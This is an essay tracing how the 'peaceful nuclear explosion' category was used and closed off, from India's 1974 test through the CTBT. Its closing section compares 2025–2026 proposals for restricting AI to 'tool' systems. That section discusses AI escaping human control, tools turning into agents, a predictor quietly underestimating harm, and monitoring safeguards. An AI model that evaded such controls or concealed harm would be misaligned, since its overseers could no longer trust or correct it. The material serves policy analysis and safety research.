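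The best guess came in June from a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata. According to the National Security Archive, he told the State Department that India had decided to test, could do so at any time, and would use the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. Pokhran, the eventual test site, is in that desert, and Indian scientists had begun building the components only weeks before. American officials discounted the report because it was not the official view of the Japanese Foreign Ministry. That was a fair reason to doubt what Murata said about Gandhi's decision, but not to ignore the location, which the United States could have kept checking with its reconnaissance satellites.

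### "Roughly even"

The main American assessment was a Special National Intelligence Estimate of 3 August 1972, attached to Sisco's briefing. It put the chances at "roughly even" that India would test a device in the next several years and call it peaceful. This was a forecast, though the National Security Archive summarises it as even odds that India had already decided. According to the estimate, Gandhi's choice at any given moment would be between "yes" and "not now".

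They did not believe the peaceful label. They thought purely civil explosions made little sense for India, and they expected that if India did test, it would go on to make at least a few devices that could serve as weapons.

They knew much less about what was happening inside the programme. They thought India could explode a device anywhere from a few days to a year after deciding to, because they did not know how much preliminary work its scientists had done. A test might surprise most Indians too, because so few people would need to know about it beforehand. Earlier rumours had predicted tests before the March 1971 elections, before Republic Day in January 1972 and before a summit with Pakistan that June. All were wrong, which probably made later rumours less credible.

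The drafters expected India to use a cave, a tunnel or a worked-out mine because drilling a vertical shaft would probably take more than a year. India chose a shaft, which gave the satellites more time to find it.

On 21 September 1972, David Schneider, then head of the State Department's India desk, told British officials that there was "no firm intelligence" of a go-ahead for the test. If Perkovich's dating is right, Gandhi gave the go-ahead that month.

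In April 1973 David Bane, the American consul in Bombay, reported that John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific representative in India, thought India "may well have decided" to test. Pinajian based this partly on Raja Ramanna's refusal to let him into the Trombay research centre for an experiment that India's own atomic energy commission had approved. Bane called Pinajian's judgement "subjective and impressionistic", but agreed that the Indians probably did not want an American looking around. A month later Pinajian got some access to the centre and noticed that the people responsible for experimental work were missing. Secretary of State William Rogers knew of Bane's report and asked for more information, but nobody seems to have followed it up properly.

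On 18 January 1974, the embassy made its last assessment before the test. The army was already digging at Pokhran, but the embassy judged an early test less likely than in previous years, because India's economic troubles had deepened and there were no rumours like those of 1972. It admitted knowing little about any debate inside the Indian government.

### The post-mortem

The intelligence agencies reviewed their own performance that summer. *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (Intelligence Community Staff, 1974) found that the Indian programme had been a low priority and that analysis and reporting on it "fell off" during the twenty months before the test. It found no "sense of urgency", and suggested that this might have reflected policymakers' attitudes. Analysts tended to assume that someone else was mainly responsible for finding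 hard evidence of India's intentions. They also concentrated on India's capabilities, which were easier to study than the intentions of Gandhi's small circle.

Someone had specifically asked the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, for photographs, but the analysts never asked the government's photographic interpreters to study them. The National Security Archive plausibly infers that the photographs covered the Thar Desert, but censors removed the report's discussion of them before its release, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the shaft was visible.

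In August 1972, analysts told the government that an Indian test was as likely as not. The reviewers criticised this estimate for "waffling judgments" and thought the evidence supported odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a decision to test. Such a small change would probably not have altered American policy, and the forecast was not clearly wrong, since India did test within two years. The worse problem was that reporting began to fall off in October 1972, only two months after the estimate.

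The U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *Indian Nuclear Capability and Intentions* (1974), a telegram sent twelve days after the test, judges the estimate more favourably, saying it "looks very good in retrospect" as a guide to Indian intentions. The diplomats were thinking mainly of its longer-term judgements, for example that India would not rush to build missiles and that foreign disapproval would not decide its policy. Those judgements held up well. But an estimate can be right about a country's general direction and still be useless as a warning, and the embassy's own January telegram gave it reason to be generous.

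### Would a better warning have helped?

In July 1972 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, asked for a study of what an Indian test would mean for the United States. Officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the arms control agency finished it on 1 September. The Ad Hoc Group's *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972) describes American influence over an Indian decision as "marginal", both before and after a test. Relations had collapsed in 1971, when Nixon sided with Pakistan in the war over Bangladesh and India signed a friendship treaty with Moscow. The officials thought an overly visible American effort could hasten a test. They were somewhat more hopeful about joint pressure, particularly if the Soviet Union took part, but doubted it would be decisive. They also warned that Washington might not learn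 of a decision until the explosion was "imminent or a fact".

The intelligence estimate in Sisco's briefing was just as discouraging about economic pressure. According to the estimate, losing all Western aid would cost India several hundred million dollars a year but probably would not make it reverse a decision. The debt payments India owed each year already equaled more than half of the aid it received, and it could respond to a cut-off by suspending them.

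One penalty the Ad Hoc Group considered was cutting scientific contacts with Indian nuclear researchers. The officials pointed out that this would also leave the United States knowing less about the programme. Pinajian's suspicions the following year support their point, because he could not have noticed that Ramanna was keeping him away if the two countries had stopped cooperating.

These doubts may have been too strong. In late 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, American intelligence detected preparations for another test at Pokhran. Richelson writes that American pressure then led India to pull back. India's government and its relations with Washington were different by then, so this doesn't prove that pressure would have worked on Gandhi. But nobody had the chance to try it in 1974, because the 1972 study had gone no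 further than Kissinger's desk.

### Neglect and the peaceful label

The documents attribute the failure to detect the test mostly to low priority. INR warned about the low priority in January 1972, and the post-mortem confirmed it two and a half years later. Nixon and Kissinger were occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union, and they placed little value on the NPT. Poor relations with India matter more in explaining why officials expected so little from pressure. The neglect continued after the post-mortem. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976) found that the post-mortem's recommendations had had little impact.

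None of these papers blames the peaceful category for the failure to detect the test, so blaming it even in part is an inference. That inference is reasonable for the period up to the summer of 1972, when analysts had a good deal of information about Indian work on explosives, much of it compatible with the studies India openly admitted. The inference is much weaker for the twenty months before the test, when the agencies were hardly looking. Gandhi's secrecy would also have hidden the test if she had planned to call it a bomb.

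American intelligence also missed India's tests in 1998, even though the country's new government had publicly promised to add nuclear weapons to its arsenal. This is further evidence against giving the "peaceful" label too much weight in explaining the 1974 failure. Richelson finds the official explanations of the two failures "strikingly similar".

The label had a clearer effect on what governments thought they could do about a test. In March 1972 Schneider told a Canadian diplomat that any punitive American measures would depend on whether the test "violated existing agreements", which was the point India disputed. The Ad Hoc Group doubted that other countries would join in sweeping penalties, "especially if the Indians label their test a PNE". Its members called the civil programme India's "pretext" and considered removing it by offering to carry out peaceful explosions for India, though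 they expected India to refuse.

They also traced part of the ambiguity to the wording of the rules. Unlike the NPT, the IAEA's founding statute does not mention explosive devices in general. The statute, which also covers countries outside the treaty, forbids only the use of safeguarded material for a "military purpose". In March 1972 the American representative at the Agency declared that "peaceful uses" in American agreements excluded nuclear explosives of any kind, and in June the British representative said the same about British agreements. India and Brazil rejected this reading. That September American officials were still seeking a similar statement from the Soviet Union, hoping to make it harder for India to call an explosion peaceful.

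## Who else used the category, and how was it closed?

At least three other governments outside the NPT took an interest in nuclear explosives that they could call peaceful. For more than twenty years, Argentina and Brazil defended the right to have them, but neither country ever exploded one. South Africa worked on them in secret and eventually built six bombs.

### South Africa

In 1969 South Africa's Atomic Energy Board set up a committee to study whether nuclear explosives could help the country's mining industry. Stumpf (1995), who later headed the state's atomic energy corporation, connects this early interest with Plowshare, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* notes that the Livermore laboratory was promoting its programme at the time. The minister of mining approved secret research on explosive devices in March 1971, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization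 of Africa* (1993), a report by inspectors who examined South Africa's programme records after the country had disarmed.

The scientists chose a gun-type design, in which a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another, making a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. In May 1974, the month of India's test, a small team near Cape Town fired a scale model with no nuclear material in it. By 1977 the board had two test shafts in the Kalahari desert and a full-sized device that lacked only its enriched uranium.

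Sources disagree on when this became a weapons programme. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) lists four different dates. An American intelligence report gives 1973. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, and the IAEA's inspectors give 1974. Stumpf gives 1977, and officials of Armscor, the state arms company, give October 1978.

The most interesting disagreement is about 1974. The inspectors write that the prime minister, John Vorster, changed the aim of the work that year to a limited nuclear deterrent. Stumpf writes that the head of government approved a peaceful explosive and a site for testing it that same year. These look like two descriptions of one decision. Stumpf's corporation had inherited the scientists who did the early work, so he had some reason to prefer the later date. The inspectors could interview the people involved, but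 South African officials had already destroyed most of the classified papers, possibly including those that would have settled the question.

South Africa's engineers could do much the same work whether the programme was called peaceful or military. By Stumpf's account, they built the 1977 device while the programme was still officially peaceful. In 1978 they built a smaller one that they could take to the Kalahari quickly, as part of a new strategy. If foreign forces threatened South Africa, the government would first hint privately to a power such as the United States that it had nuclear weapons. If that brought no help, it might announce them or explode one underground. The explosion would have been a military threat, but the same shaft and a very similar device could have been used for a mining experiment.

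Unlike India, which announced its peaceful explosion, South Africa kept its peaceful programme top secret. Stumpf says this was mainly because uranium enrichment was a sensitive subject, but also because foreign governments were turning against civil explosions, as their reaction to India's test showed. The label was therefore little use to South African diplomats. It may have been more useful inside the government, where a minister of mining could authorise work on a nuclear explosive before anyone had openly decided to have a bomb. The interest in mining may well have been sincere at first, but that is harder to believe after 1974, when the government was preparing a test site for a technology it was no longer willing to mention.

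The Soviet Union spotted the shafts at this site by satellite in the summer of 1977, before South Africa could use them, and told Washington. Under pressure from abroad, Vorster had his scientists abandon the shafts. The scientists later completed six devices. De Klerk ordered the devices destroyed in February 1990, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991.

### Argentina and Brazil

The Latin American countries had tried to deal with the problem in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and its drafting explains why Argentina and Brazil could read it so differently from Mexico. García Robles described the drafting to other non-aligned delegates in February 1967, about a week after the treaty's members adopted the text, and Trivedi (1967) reported his remarks to New Delhi in *Telegram from Ambassador Trivedi on Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament*.

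The drafters' early definition depended partly on the owner's intention. They dropped it because, García Robles said, a country could own 100 devices and say it did not mean to use them in war. Some drafters then suggested covering any device that shared some of a weapon's characteristics, but others objected that peaceful devices would share some too. They compromised by covering devices with "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for warlike purposes".

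The new wording shifted the question from the owner's intentions to the object itself, but it was vague. Trivedi immediately raised a newspaper editorial's argument that a device without a casing and fuse still needed to be "weaponized" and might count as peaceful. García Robles conceded that the articles on weapons and peaceful explosions could be read in different ways, and that the countries would ultimately have to trust one another. He also said that only Panama and Nicaragua, which hoped for new canals, had been interested in a right to peaceful explosions, and that neither would have the technology in the foreseeable future. Argentina and Brazil had much better prospects of acquiring it.

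The treaty bound neither country in any case. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) explains that Argentina had not ratified it and Brazil had not waived a clause that delayed its entry into force. Both countries built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection. Wrobel, in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, writes that the right to peaceful explosions became "a question of principle" for Brazil, and its diplomats also wanted to keep "the nuclear path" open. The Brazilian military dug a deep shaft at its Cachimbo base in the Amazon that looked very much like a place to test a bomb.

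After civilian governments returned in the 1980s, the two countries began to open their nuclear plants to each other. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello closed the Cachimbo shaft and told the UN General Assembly that Brazil rejected nuclear test explosions, even for peaceful purposes. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, he and his Argentine counterpart set up a shared system of accounting and mutual inspection that November, and the two governments signed a binding agreement in July 1991.

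Argentina and Brazil state in a separate clause of the 1991 agreement that at present nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a military one by technical means, and they give up both for as long as this remains true. Fisher had made this argument in 1966, and Brazil had resisted it for 25 years. The clause lets them reopen the subject if someone invents an explosive that could not serve as a weapon. Both countries brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for themselves in 1994 and later joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

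Of the four governments, only India carried out an explosion, but all four wanted the category partly out of civil interest in nuclear explosives and partly to have a military option. It is now hard to tell how much each reason mattered. The category did not necessarily make them want weapons. They had stayed out of the NPT partly to keep their options open, and South Africa and India both had security fears that would have existed without Plowshare. The best evidence that the category itself led a government towards the bomb comes from South Africa, and it depends on Stumpf's dates being right.

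Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked secretly on nuclear weapons while they were members of the NPT. Once inspectors found the work, those governments could not defend it as research on peaceful nuclear explosions, because that excuse was not open to NPT members.

### Suppliers change their contracts

Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India on 22 May 1974, four days after the test. That December it announced that future customers would have to promise not to use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. Canadian and Indian negotiators spent two years looking for terms on which the power station in Rajasthan could continue. They nearly reached agreement in early 1976, but the Canadian cabinet rejected the proposed terms, and on 18 May 1976 Canada ended the cooperation permanently.

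The other exporters made a similar change. From 1975 the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union and France, which was outside the NPT, met privately in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their first guidelines in 1978. These require a buyer's government to give a formal assurance that explicitly excludes any use leading to a nuclear explosive device. The assurance closes the gap in the CIRUS agreement, because the buyer can no longer claim that an explosion is permitted because it is peaceful.

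But suppliers could impose the new wording only on countries that still needed something from them. India had CIRUS, its own uranium and a plant to extract plutonium. Its engineers finished the second Rajasthan reactor without Canada and then copied the design for further power stations, which they did not have to open to inspectors. Canada had made its objection clear, but had given up most of its remaining influence over India's programme. After a 1978 American law required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, the United States stopped supplying fuel to Tarapur, and in 1982 France agreed to supply it instead.

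South Africa's experience was similar. In 1976 the United States refused to send more fuel for a South African research reactor, although the IAEA had inspected the reactor since 1965. South Africa then enriched the uranium for the fuel itself, in the same plant that made the uranium for its bombs. Stumpf complains that his country also lost its seat on the IAEA's board in 1977, and that members barred it from the Agency's 1979 General Conference in India. He points out that nobody had treated India that way. South Africa's racial policies explain most of the difference, but his complaint is fair on the nuclear facts, because India had announced a nuclear explosion while South Africa had only been caught preparing for one.

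### The superpowers keep the category

On 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which seemed to support India's position. The treaty barred them from testing nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, but it did not apply to peaceful explosions, which they left for a separate agreement. American diplomats in New Delhi reported that Indian newspapers were treating this as proof that an underground explosion need not have a military motive.

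The US State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* gave embassies a reply to use, which was that the separate agreement would only prevent cheating on the new limit. If peaceful explosions had no limit, a weapons laboratory could test a 500-kiloton warhead and claim to be digging a reservoir. The two governments therefore needed a way to check that explosions away from the test sites were not helping either of them develop advanced weapons. Such checks would be no use for a country at an early stage of nuclear development, because any nuclear explosion would add to its ability to make weapons "regardless of motives or intentions".

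This reasoning was sound. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads, so an observer at one of their civil explosions would be checking whether it taught them anything new. For a country with no warheads, any working device would itself be new. But the reply did not address Trivedi's 1967 complaint. The superpowers had not accepted his offer of inspection for everyone, and they were now designing inspections for their own explosions.

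The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. It limited a single explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for a weapons test. A group of explosions fired in quick succession could total up to 1.5 megatons, provided that the other side could identify each one and confirm that it stayed within 150 kilotons. The explosions once planned for the Panama canal would have averaged about 480 kilotons, so the treaty ruled that plan out.

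Before each project, the government responsible had to tell the other side the purpose, location, depth and planned yield. If a group of explosions totaled more than 150 kilotons, observers from the other country could measure the yields on site with their own instruments. Above 500 kilotons, they could also set up a local network of seismometers. The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for decades, so this was a considerable concession.

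An agreed statement attached to the treaty came closer to a useful definition. The two governments agreed that testing a new explosive was not a peaceful application, even if they meant to use the explosive for civil work later, and that such tests had to take place at their weapons test sites, under the rules for weapons. By this standard, more than half of Plowshare's 27 tests were not peaceful applications, and India's first explosion would hardly have been one either, though the statement bound only the two countries that signed it.

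Nobody used the observation rules for a real project. The two treaties did not enter into force until December 1990, after the governments had negotiated stricter verification. The Soviet Union had carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988.

### China holds out

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 removed the distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosions. Article I forbids members to carry out a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", or to encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The ban also applies to the nuclear powers, which addresses India's main objection to the NPT.

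China nearly prevented this. Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) describes the Geneva negotiations, which she followed for a group of British organisations while openly favouring a complete ban. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that disarmament treaties should never hinder peaceful science. He also said that a populous country with little energy and few minerals per person could not give up a potentially useful technology for ever. A Chinese general acknowledged that both superpowers had abandoned their programmes over environmental damage and poor economic results, but he did not think this justified a ban.

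For two years, most delegates assumed that China's demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions was a bargaining chip. They became less sure in 1996, when China kept putting effort and prestige into the demand despite having almost no support. Johnson does not settle whether the Chinese government really wanted to use such explosions. By June it had defended them so publicly that it needed some concession to sign.

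China proposed that only the recognised nuclear powers should carry out peaceful explosions, under strict international monitoring. India then suggested an amendment to include any party that "had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion". Apart from the nuclear powers, this described only India. The NPT's cut-off date had denied India the status of a nuclear power, and India was trying to use its 1974 test to gain part of that status. The amendment also embarrassed China, India's rival, which could not easily explain why its own peaceful explosions would be safer than India's. Pakistan, which was close to China, opposed peaceful explosions altogether because they helped weapons spread.

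In February 1996 Iran proposed a seemingly painless compromise. A country could ask permission for a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances, but would need the votes of four-fifths of the treaty's members. Several governments that disliked peaceful explosions were interested because they expected no request would ever succeed.

Campaigners and some delegations then pointed out that a country would have to do research to show that its explosion had real civil benefits before it could make a request. Weapons laboratories could therefore justify years of design work as preparation for a request, even if no one ever made one. If every member had the same right, the clause would also weaken the NPT's ban on such work. India's history made the danger easy to see, because its scientists had spent most of the decade before 1974 on what the government described as studies. Australia, Canada,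 Germany, Japan and Mexico led the opposition, although some opponents had welcomed the idea at first.

On 6 June Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban. His next proposal would have required every review conference to consider lifting it. Canadian diplomats persuaded him to accept a weaker version, and the chairman put their joint text into his draft on 28 June.

### What it would take to reopen the question

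The compromise is in Article VIII, which deals with reviews of the treaty. A government that wanted to carry out a peaceful explosion legally would have to get through a long series of steps:

- The treaty must be in force. The first review conference would normally meet ten years after that.
- A member must ask the conference to consider peaceful explosions, and the conference must agree by consensus that they may be permitted.
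- The conference must then work out an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits" of the explosions.
- A majority of all members must support holding a separate conference on the amendment.
- At that conference a majority of members must vote in favour, and none may vote against.
- Every country that voted in favour must ratify the change before it takes effect.

One determined opponent could stop the process at either the review conference or the amendment conference. The condition ruling out military benefits may be even harder to meet, since nobody knows how to build a nuclear explosive that has none. China could say that it had preserved the possibility of peaceful explosions, while the other governments could be fairly sure that none would ever be permitted.

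The article also seems to have removed the opportunity for research that had worried opponents of the Iranian plan. A laboratory could still claim to be preparing for a future request, but its government would have trouble funding a project with so little chance of approval.

### Article V falls out of use

The members of the NPT gradually agreed to stop expecting anything from Article V, but they did not repeal it. Amending the treaty would have needed the consent of all the nuclear powers and a majority of the other members, and a government that tried to change one article might have led others to try to change the rest.

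The 1990 review conference failed to adopt a final declaration, mainly because its members disagreed about nuclear testing, but they did agree on a passage about peaceful explosions. William Waldegrave, a British minister, reported the wording to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). According to the agreed passage, the potential of such explosions had "not been sufficiently demonstrated", no country had ever asked the IAEA for one, and no nuclear power had an active programme. This wording left room for members to change their minds later. At the 1995 conference the British delegation took the firmer position that nuclear explosions had no useful peaceful applications (Hansard, 1995).

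By 2000 the test ban was open for signature, and that year's review conference affirmed that governments should interpret Article V in light of it. On this reading, Article V is a promise to share the benefits of something that the members intend to forbid. The solution is neat, but it depends on a treaty that has still not entered into force.

### The test ban in 2026

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 187 signatures and 178 ratifications of the CTBT as of 10 March 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports a 179th ratification by September. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 listed countries that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications were still missing when the treaty's supporters met in September 2025. China, the United States,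 Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. His energy secretary suggested that he meant experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the treaty allows. The White House had not confirmed this by May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a statement by groups that oppose any return to testing. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States also voted for the first time against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, and was the only country to vote against it.

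In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly exploding a small device, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, near its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. The test ban organisation's monitoring stations recorded two faint events twelve seconds apart that day, but the organisation's head said they were too weak to identify. The stations can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more. Norwegian seismologists found a signal that an explosion could have caused, but they could not rule out a small earthquake. Inspectors could visit such a site only if the test ban treaty were in force. China denies the charge, and Russia denies similar ones.

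These disputes are about weapons. Under a ban on all nuclear explosions, China would gain nothing by saying that an explosion was for mining, so governments argue instead about whether an explosion took place at all. They can at least check that with instruments when the explosion is large enough.

No country has openly resumed testing, but the threats remain. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could set off others and start an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). That spring, the NPT's members had failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* cites diplomats who said that the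 American delegation insisted on criticising Iran in the text and that Iran refused to accept it, a dispute that was not about peaceful explosions.

### India's exemption

By then India had long since regained most of the nuclear trade that suppliers had cut off. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civil nuclear trade. India would divide its nuclear plants into civil and military ones, open the civil ones to the IAEA, and continue the halt on testing it had declared after its 1998 explosions. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

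Supporters of the exemption said that India had not passed its technology to other countries and that inspectors would see more of its reactors. Critics replied that South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had given up their explosives programmes and accepted full inspection to get the same trade, while India kept its weapons. Both points are true. In its agreement with the United States, India promised not to use American supplies for any nuclear explosive device, and it later accepted similar wording from Canada, so the exemption did not revive the category of peaceful nuclear explosions.

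If India had listed CIRUS as a civil reactor, it would have had to let inspectors in, and listing it as military would have come close to admitting that India had broken its 1956 promise. India instead agreed to close CIRUS, and shut it down on 31 December 2010. The plutonium the reactor had made over fifty years stayed in India, outside international safeguards.

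## How do AI proposals define the tools they would permit?

Governments gave up very little by banning peaceful nuclear explosions in 1996, because almost nobody had a use for them by then. But people already use AI widely and expect much more from it, so several proposals would restrict only the most dangerous systems and leave useful tools largely unrestricted. The effect of these proposals depends on how they define a tool.

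Three detailed proposals from 2025 respond to the fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage "Tool AI" instead. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) sets out a research plan for "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the text of a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI development above fixed limits. Scher,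 Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to warn about advanced AI.

### Tools and agents

The distinction between tools and agents became prominent in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both kinds of system first calculate which action would best achieve some result, given the available data. A tool then presents the calculation to a person, along with the action's likely side effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but does not drive the car.

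Suppose someone asks a powerful system to prevent human suffering, and it produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. If the system is a tool, a person can read both plans and reject the first. But the software that produced the plans could be identical in a tool and an agent, since Karnofsky's definitions differ only in the last step, when a tool reports its results and an agent acts on them.

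In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that companies could supply many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of one general agent. Aguirre borrows from this idea when he suggests that engineers could combine limited components into a powerful system that people can still understand.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen doubted that tools would stay tools, because an agent is worth more to its owner than a system that waits for someone to approve each step. He also expected agents to be better at answering questions, because they can choose which data to examine and which calculations to run. This argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show that a tool is dangerous while it remains a tool. Events have supported the argument so far. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general AI had been tool-like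 mainly because it was not yet competent enough for people to trust it with complex actions, and that companies were already shifting their efforts to agents.

### What the system is for

The easiest way to define a tool is by its purpose, and the European Union's AI Act sorts some systems this way. Aguirre defines Tool AI partly by purpose, as AI that enhances human capabilities and "supports human decision-making". Almost any seller could describe almost any product that way. His examples include "advanced coding assistants" and "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so a system can be an agent by Karnofsky's definition and a tool by Aguirre's.

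Aguirre's definition also requires "guaranteed control". People must stay closely involved and make the important decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do, by stating a probability of failure and justifying the figure. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already do this. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide such guarantees for AI, but he admits this is a very ambitious programme.

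Under MIRI's draft treaty, the developer's purpose matters much less. If a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that trained a forbidden model could not defend itself by saying the model was for medical research, just as a party to the NPT cannot defend a nuclear explosive by saying it is for digging canals.

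The exceptions, however, do depend on purpose. The Coalition Technical Body, which the draft creates to run the agreement, could authorise training above the limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director-general deems safe, although the United States or China could veto the decision. The draft also permits and encourages research on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A medical purpose would not be enough to meet that condition, because the condition concerns what the research leads to. But officials would often have to judge this before anyone knew the results. For example, a better way of training a model on proteins might turn out to work just as well on other kinds of data.

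### How the system is built

Bengio and colleagues focus instead on the design. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals, and "affordances" (the actions open to it) to escape human control, and that taking away any one of the three should remove most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data it has received, and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be true by averaging over the theories. In symbols, where X is the question, Y the answer, D the data and T a theory:

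P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose a programmer wants to know whether a patch will repair a fault. The world model gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the fault is in the part of the program the patch changes, and 0.3 to the theory that it is elsewhere. If the patch would work with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, it has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 probability of working. Given the theories and their probabilities, there is only one correct answer, so a perfect system could not choose a different one to influence the programmer. A real system would use a neural network to approximate the calculation, and its errors would make some other answers possible. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a problem they still have to manage.

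The test for goals is whether training makes the system prefer one outcome over another. A program that sorts pictures has no preference if it learns only to report accurate probabilities, but it gains one if its trainers count one category twice as heavily as another. A language model trained only to predict human writing also has no goals in this sense, but companies usually then train it with human ratings, which gives it some.

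A model without goals can still be used to pursue one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve something, carry out each answer with other software, and feed the results back in. The combined system would be an agent, even though the model itself was unchanged. To prevent this, they propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm each answer could do and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

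*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, makes a more formal argument about the "Predictor", the part of Scientist AI that answers questions. To be dangerous, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare before training starts and that nothing in the training directly rewards them. On those assumptions, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that does more than a stated amount of harm when used with safeguards. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by Bengio's Montreal nonprofit LawZero, presents this as a safety case for an AI with no goals of its own. The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, and the paper states that people could still use the Predictor in an agentic system.

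Some researchers want to use the Predictor as part of a system that acts on the world. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one in which agentic software proposes installing a patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer of software allows the installation only if the forecasts stay within preset limits. The Predictor may well make such a system safer, but a rule that exempted non-agentic AI would have to specify whether the exemption covered the whole system or only the Predictor.

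*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would fail in the same ways as agentic AI, and questions whether a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. If these criticisms are right, a system could meet the design's definition and still be dangerous.

### What the system can do

Aguirre's main scheme relies on measured capability. He sorts systems by whether they are strong in each of three properties:

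- A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform, "or can easily be made to perform", tasks with many steps or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. A self-driving car qualifies.
- It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, qualifies.
- It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies.

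The rules become stricter as a system gains more of these properties. A developer could train a system that is strong in one of them without telling anybody, although regulators might ask for evidence of safety before its release. If the system were strong in two, the developer would have to register the training with a national authority, and later submit a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) and allow independent audits. If it were strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need a stronger safety case and an off switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre doesn't ban this combination, but he expects the burden to keep companies away from it until they can make it safe.

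He would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody had been careless. Developers could return to the ordinary liability rules by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used little computation, or that they could guarantee its safety. "Weak" means roughly below human expert level, and "narrow" means limited to a fixed set of tasks. A "passive" system is one that is "very limited in its ability even under modest modification" to act without direct human control.

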